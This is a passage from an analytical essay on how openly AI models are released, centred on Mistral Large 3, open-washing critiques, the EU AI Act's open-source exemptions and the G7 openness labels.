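None of this justifies Proton's advertising. An app's code can show what leaves a user's phone, but not what happens on Proton's servers, where the models run. Outsiders therefore could not use that code to verify that Lumo was private, as Proton had promised they could. A fairer entry might mark the model features as not applicable and grade the routing, the hidden instructions and the server code instead. Lumo would have done badly on those too, given what Proton had published by September 2025.

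## What the rankings show about partial releases

The French company Mistral released Mistral Large 3 on 2 December 2025. Anyone can download the base model and the end-user model under Apache 2.0. Graders for the European Open Source AI Index found no information about the training data, no training code and no paper, and the model card mostly explains how to run the model. In its announcement, *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025), Mistral AI calls the model both "open-source" and "open weight".

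On the same day, Liesenfeld (2025) accused Mistral of open-washing because it treated the two terms as equivalent. Mistral had recently signed an OSI letter in favour of open data, which made the secrecy more jarring. Liesenfeld granted that the model met a need for strong European models and helped organisations keep their data under local control. But he argued that Europe needed usable training data more than another set of weights.

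### The argument against partial releases

Partial releases were already common in the 2023 survey. Liesenfeld and colleagues found that many of the 15 projects built on somebody else's base model and inherited its undocumented data. At best half shared their tuning data. Building on another developer's model is still common. In the European Open Source AI Index of August 2026, 24 of the 123 entries are models that other developers built on Llama or Mistral weights.

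Developers can also inherit legal problems. Liesenfeld and colleagues called Falcon's commercial release a direct violation of the research-only terms on its Baize tuning data. Whether a dataset's terms bind a model trained on it is a separate legal question, but a buyer would want to know about it.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse turned such cases into a general argument in 2024:

1. Outsiders cannot inspect how a model was made, or rebuild it, from the weights alone.
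2. The label "open source" brings a company a better reputation and lighter legal duties.
3. If one feature is enough to earn the label, companies gain by opening that feature and withholding the rest.
4. People who judge openness should therefore look at many features and grade each by degree.

### What people can do with weights alone

Weights are more useful than this argument implies. Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion weights, but a compressed version runs on one server with eight high-end processors. An organisation can adapt and use it without sending confidential documents to anyone else.

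A downloaded model also keeps working when a supplier or a government withdraws access. Mozilla co-founder Baker (2026) recalls in *Europe and Open Source AI* that the US government suspended access to Anthropic's most capable models in June 2026 on national-security grounds. It lifted the controls within weeks, but European users had no say in either decision. Many people now choose downloadable models. On 14 July 2026, the six most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were all open models from Chinese companies.

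Baker also writes that these users can't learn which decisions went into the model or trace where its data came from. They have the right to develop it further on their own, but little of the experience they would need. Baker therefore advises European institutions to have an exit plan before they adopt a model whose makers do not develop it collaboratively.

Weights are useful, but they don't replace information about how a model was made. Without documented data, testers can still write new questions that cannot have been in the training text, and they can check whether a model produces illegal content. Liesenfeld therefore overstated the point in writing that "true performance evaluation and compliance testing are impossible" without such documentation. But testers then cannot rule out that a good score on an old benchmark comes from memorised answers, or find out whether the maker respected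 authors' rights.

### Data that makers cannot publish

Some data is private, copyrighted or illegal to share, which is a problem even for makers who want to be open. Open Future's *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union* (2026) describes how copyright restrictions and legal uncertainty hold back European research groups, even though they have substantial public funding to build open models.

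Liesenfeld and Dingemanse make an exception for data that may be harmful to release unchecked, but they do not accept this as a reason to disclose nothing, especially when a company advertises its model as open source. They also deny that the only choices are to publish everything or just the weights, which they call "homeopathic openness".

The OSI's definition is a compromise, since it allows makers to describe data that they cannot share. It also requires much more than a licence, though Liesenfeld and Dingemanse had feared earlier in 2024 that it would not. Mistral Large 3 does not meet the definition, because Mistral released neither the training code nor a description of the data.

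The OSI and its critics therefore disagree about models whose makers describe all their data but withhold some of it. A company that describes nothing meets neither side's standard. But a detailed description can still invite lawsuits, which Liesenfeld and Dingemanse believe is why companies are so vague. They offer no direct evidence of motive, and companies such as DeepSeek may have commercial reasons instead.

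### The reputation that the label brings

Companies value the label "open source". Liesenfeld and Dingemanse collected examples of its use by Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and the makers of Falcon and Yi. Most come from what they call "release by blogpost", in which a company announces its model in a post with tables of benchmark scores that look scientific but have not been peer reviewed. Journalists often repeat the label. When Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, *Wired* and *Fortune* called it open source in their headlines.

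These examples show that the label spreads easily, but not how many customers, researchers or investors it attracts, which would be much harder to measure.

### What the EU AI Act excuses

The legal benefit is easier to check. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse worked from a February 2024 draft of the rules and feared that providers of open models would not have to disclose their training data in detail. The European Commission publishes the final rules in *Article 53* and explains them in plainer language in its *General FAQ*. The rules apply to providers of general-purpose models, which include most large language models.

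| Duty | Who gets the information | Open-source providers |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation of training, testing and results | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Excused |
| Documentation on capabilities, limits and training data | Companies that build the model into their products | Excused |
| A representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | Not applicable | Excused |
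| A policy for complying with copyright law | Not applicable | Required |
| A summary of the training content | The public | Required |

Models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, lose all these exemptions however open they are.

Every provider must publish the vague public summary, including those that keep their models closed, although Liesenfeld and Dingemanse wrote that open-source providers would publish it "instead" of technical documentation. The draft in Algolia's *Article 52c* already had this structure. The exemption deprives only authorities and business customers of information, because the documents it covers would not have gone to the public. A regulator can ask the maker of a closed model for its technical file, but the maker of an exempt open model need not have one.

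An older page of the European Open Source AI Index warns that the AI Act does not define openness. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) have since supplied much of the missing definition, though they are not legally binding. To qualify for the Act's exemptions for open-source models, a provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model free of charge.

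Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence fails if it allows only research or requires extra permission above a certain number of users. The Commission also treats collecting personal data in exchange for access as payment, unless the data serves only to keep the model secure. This could be a problem for Llama 4, since Meta asks downloaders for personal details. The guidelines do permit narrow, proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses, so BloomZ's responsible AI licence might pass, even though the index no longer gives such licences full marks.

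None of the conditions concerns training code or data. The Commission acknowledges that an open licence does not necessarily reveal much about the data or copyright compliance. It therefore kept the copyright policy and the public summary compulsory for everyone, but left data out of the test for open source.

### Whether Mistral Large 3 qualifies

Mistral's licence and weights appear to meet the Commission's conditions, so the exemption probably depends on systemic risk. The law presumes this risk once training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per weight for each token. Mistral Large 3 uses only 41 billion of its weights for any one token, so it would reach the threshold at

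10^25 ÷ (6 × 41 × 10^9) ≈ 41 trillion tokens.

That is nearly three times what DeepSeek reported for the base model of R1, so Mistral Large 3 may well be below the threshold. But Mistral's announcement gives only the number of processors, 3,000, and not how long the training took or how much text it used, so readers cannot tell whether the exemption applies.

Mistral must publish a summary of the training content in either case. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, but Mistral Large 3 came out later and has no grace period. The index's entry from April 2026 mentions no summary. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

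The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026). It seems to have left the documentation exemption in Article 53 unchanged, because the Commission's website marks amended passages and shows none in that article.

The public summaries of training data required by the EU AI Act could also raise some models in the ranking. Their level of detail will depend on a template from the AI Office, but a list of sources is already enough for a data grade in the index.

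### Whether the label encourages secrecy

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse compare open source AI with fair trade coffee. Campaigners created the fair trade label to get better terms for farmers and labourers. Within a decade, Starbucks and Nestlé were using it as a marketing tool, and sociologists found that large companies had weakened the standards behind it. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse expect the same to happen to "open source" if a licence alone is enough to qualify.

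The EU's rules support part of this prediction. A company that publishes its weights, with some information on architecture and use, can get the full exemption. Publishing the dataset as well would bring no further exemption and might lead to lawsuits.

The "open source" label is probably not the main cause of secrecy, since makers of closed models don't use it and also withhold their data. If companies no longer got any credit for releasing weights, some might release their data, but others might stop releasing weights. No longer calling Mistral Large 3 "open source" would make its description more accurate, but nobody knows whether it would make the next model more open.

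Liesenfeld and Dingemanse also argue that open-washing harms smaller projects, because well-funded companies get the attention and money that more open developers need. Their evidence is that some small developers had given up on building their own models and were using Meta's or Mistral's instead. This could equally mean that free weights saved those developers a lot of money. Apertus, YuLan-Mini and Olmo 3 all came out after Llama 3, so highly open projects still exist, though there might have been more of them without the competition.

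### Degrees, thresholds and safety

A court or regulator has to decide whether an exemption applies, and an openness score of "7 out of 12" does not settle that. Legislators could set a cutoff score, or they could set several requirements, as the EU's test does, so that the yes-or-no decision does not depend on a single feature. They could add a detailed description of the data to the EU's requirements without using a score.

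Baker proposes combining the two approaches for public funding. Projects would have to meet the OSI's definition to get any money, and more open ones would get more money and computing time. Baker also wants a public body to make sure that companies claiming the AI Act's exemptions meet published criteria.

A more detailed grade for openness still does not measure safety, as Liesenfeld and Dingemanse partly concede. They argue that models with disclosed data are safer because outsiders can audit them. Audits can catch problems in the training text but do little to stop a criminal from misusing a capable model. The index also awards points for downloadable weights, which make such misuse harder to prevent. The AI Act sensibly treats openness and safety separately when it withdraws the exemptions from models with systemic risk.

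However, safety is a poor excuse for releasing only the weights. A company that has published its weights has already given up most of its control over misuse. Withholding every description of the data then mainly hinders auditors, although some datasets might help malicious users.

### Other measures of openness

In May 2026 the G7's digital ministers approved a non-binding shared vocabulary for open AI. The ministers describe openness as a spectrum with several elements and ask people to stop using "open" without saying which parts of a model are available. They also name "open washing" as a practice to avoid. All four of their labels require free access to the model's weights and the code for running it.

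| G7 label | Licence | Training code | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Open source | Released | All released |
| Open Source AI | Open source | Released | Released, or described in detail where sharing is impossible |
| Open Weights AI | Open source | Not required | Not required |
| Weights Available AI | Restricts use | Not required | Not required |

The Open Source Initiative (2026) helped draft the G7 text. It acknowledges that the text is stricter than its own definition, because makers may withhold data only where sharing it is legally or technically impossible.

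Under the G7's scheme, Mistral Large 3 fits the description of Open Weights AI, while the Llama models belong in the lowest group because of Meta's licence. The European index instead ranks Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 above Mistral Large 3, because it adds up points for licensing and documentation, and Meta's better documentation makes up for its worse licence. The G7's order is more useful to a business that wants to adapt and sell a model, but a researcher may learn more from Meta's documentation.

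*The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, by the analyst firm RedMonk, applies the G7's labels to 68 prominent models. It classes 28 as closed, 20 as Open Weights AI, 20 as Weights Available AI and none as open source. RedMonk left out OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia, which provide data, code and weights, because they were not competitive with the others. The result therefore describes leading models. Like the European index, it shows that their makers rarely release more than the weights. RedMonk expects "open weights" to become the normal term for such models and welcomes this, since "open source" could then keep its older meaning in software.

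Two other measures cover the parts of a release in more detail. The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework sorts models into tiers based on 17 components from across their development. A release without data or training code lacks many of the components that count toward the higher tiers. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which certifies technology that serves the public, requires all the data used in a system to be available, so Mistral Large 3 would fail its standard.

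Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure using a wide range of indicators and methods, including interviews. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse objected in 2024 that outsiders could not scrutinise or contest its individual data points, unlike those of their own leaderboard.

### Who has taken up the method

The clearest example of other researchers adopting the method is in music. After a survey, *MusGO* divided the features into essential and desirable ones. The European index then drew on *MusGO* to double its coverage of audio models. This is good evidence that others can use the method and improve on it.

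Influence on governments is harder to establish. The G7's account of openness closely resembles Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's idea that openness is composite and gradient, but it does not cite them. Solaiman and the Linux Foundation had published similar ideas, and the OSI worked directly on the draft.

Dingemanse also claimed in August 2025 that the maintainers had got model providers "like Mistral" to retreat from "open source" to the more precise "open weights", but gave no date, example or correspondence. Mistral's website advertised "the best open source models" in 2024, and the company's December 2025 announcement does use "open weight" several times. But the announcement also places Mistral Large 3 among "open-source models" and promises customers the transparency of open source. If Mistral did retreat, it had partly returned to the old wording within four months of Dingemanse's claim,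 and Liesenfeld was criticising the company for it again.
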